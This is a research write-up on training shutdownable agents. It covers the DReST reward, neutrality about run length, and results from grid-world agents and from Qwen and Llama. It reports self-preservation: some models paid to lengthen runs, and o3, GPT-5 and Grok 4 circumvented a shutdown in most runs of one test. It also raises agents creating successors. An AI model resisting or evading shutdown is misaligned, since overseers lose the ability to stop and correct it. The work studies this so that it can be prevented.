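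λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (coin value / m)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same total of 1 before the first factor is applied. The first factor then favours whichever length the agent has chosen less often. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, if the first run was short, the total for a second short run is multiplied by about 0.95 and the total for a long one by about 1.05. An agent with no memory cannot alternate between lengths, so it does best to choose each length half the time.

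Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested this on simple agents in grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural-network agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Neutrality ranged from 0, for an agent that always chose the same run length, to 1, for one that chose two lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length of its run. With the PPO learning algorithm, DReST agents scored 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 and 0.67. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the random choices helped by keeping the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

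A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written scenarios. In the main test, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for a run of any given length. Doing so raised its expected score overall.

For example, suppose a short run scores 10, a long run scores 20, and each has a 50% chance. The model can give up 1 point, whichever run occurs, to raise the chance of a long run to 90%. This raises its expected score from 15 to 18, so a model that maximises its expected score gives up the point. A neutral model treats the chances as fixed, and giving up the point lowers the score of both runs, so it keeps the point.

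| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After | Scenarios where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The training used only choices between guaranteed outcomes, so the models had carried the behaviour over to a new kind of problem. The transfer was far from complete, since Qwen still gave an average probability of 30% to paying. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every run length, a case in which a neutral agent should influence it. All the choices were hypothetical, so neither model had a real opportunity to resist shutdown.

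Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents lose performance. Even if pressing the delay button would let a neutral agent collect far more coins, it presses the button only half the time, and Thorstad shows that the number of lost coins has no upper limit. But with two run lengths, the agent loses at most half of what it could have collected, because it chooses the better length half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss. They cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents would still be useful in uncertain environments, and plan to test it.

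Neutrality does not solve the problem of successors either. In a reply below the revised paper, one of its authors accepts that a neutral agent might create other agents if that helped it in runs of every length. But exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing just to avoid an earlier shutdown, so people could probably notice and intervene.

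An offset has no effect on an agent that is already neutral, because the agent compares only runs of the same length. A designer could still spoil the training by adding a positive constant to the DReST reward at every step, since longer runs would then earn more.

### Have shutdown tests varied the offset?

None of these experiments varied the offset. Cullen and colleagues rewarded their agents for coins and gave 0 for everything else. Tests of commercial language models have changed the instructions instead, so they don't show how behaviour depends on the rewards used in training. In one test that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking the models to comply lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but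 only to 72% for Grok 4.

The closest evidence comes from the imitation experiments, where a constant reward of 0.69 or −0.69 per step determined whether an agent could increase its total reward by ending an episode. But those agents had no shutdown button to press or disable.

The grid worlds would allow a direct test. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, the agent has 2 steps to collect a coin worth 2, or can press the delay button and collect a coin worth 4 in 3 steps. Without discounting, both choices give the same total reward at an offset of −2. In an example from Thorstad, the button extends a run from 2 steps to 5 and lets the agent collect two coins instead of one. If each coin is worth 1, the totals are equal at an offset of −1/3. At an offset of −1, an agent with the ordinary reward should therefore delay its shutdown in the first grid but not in the second.
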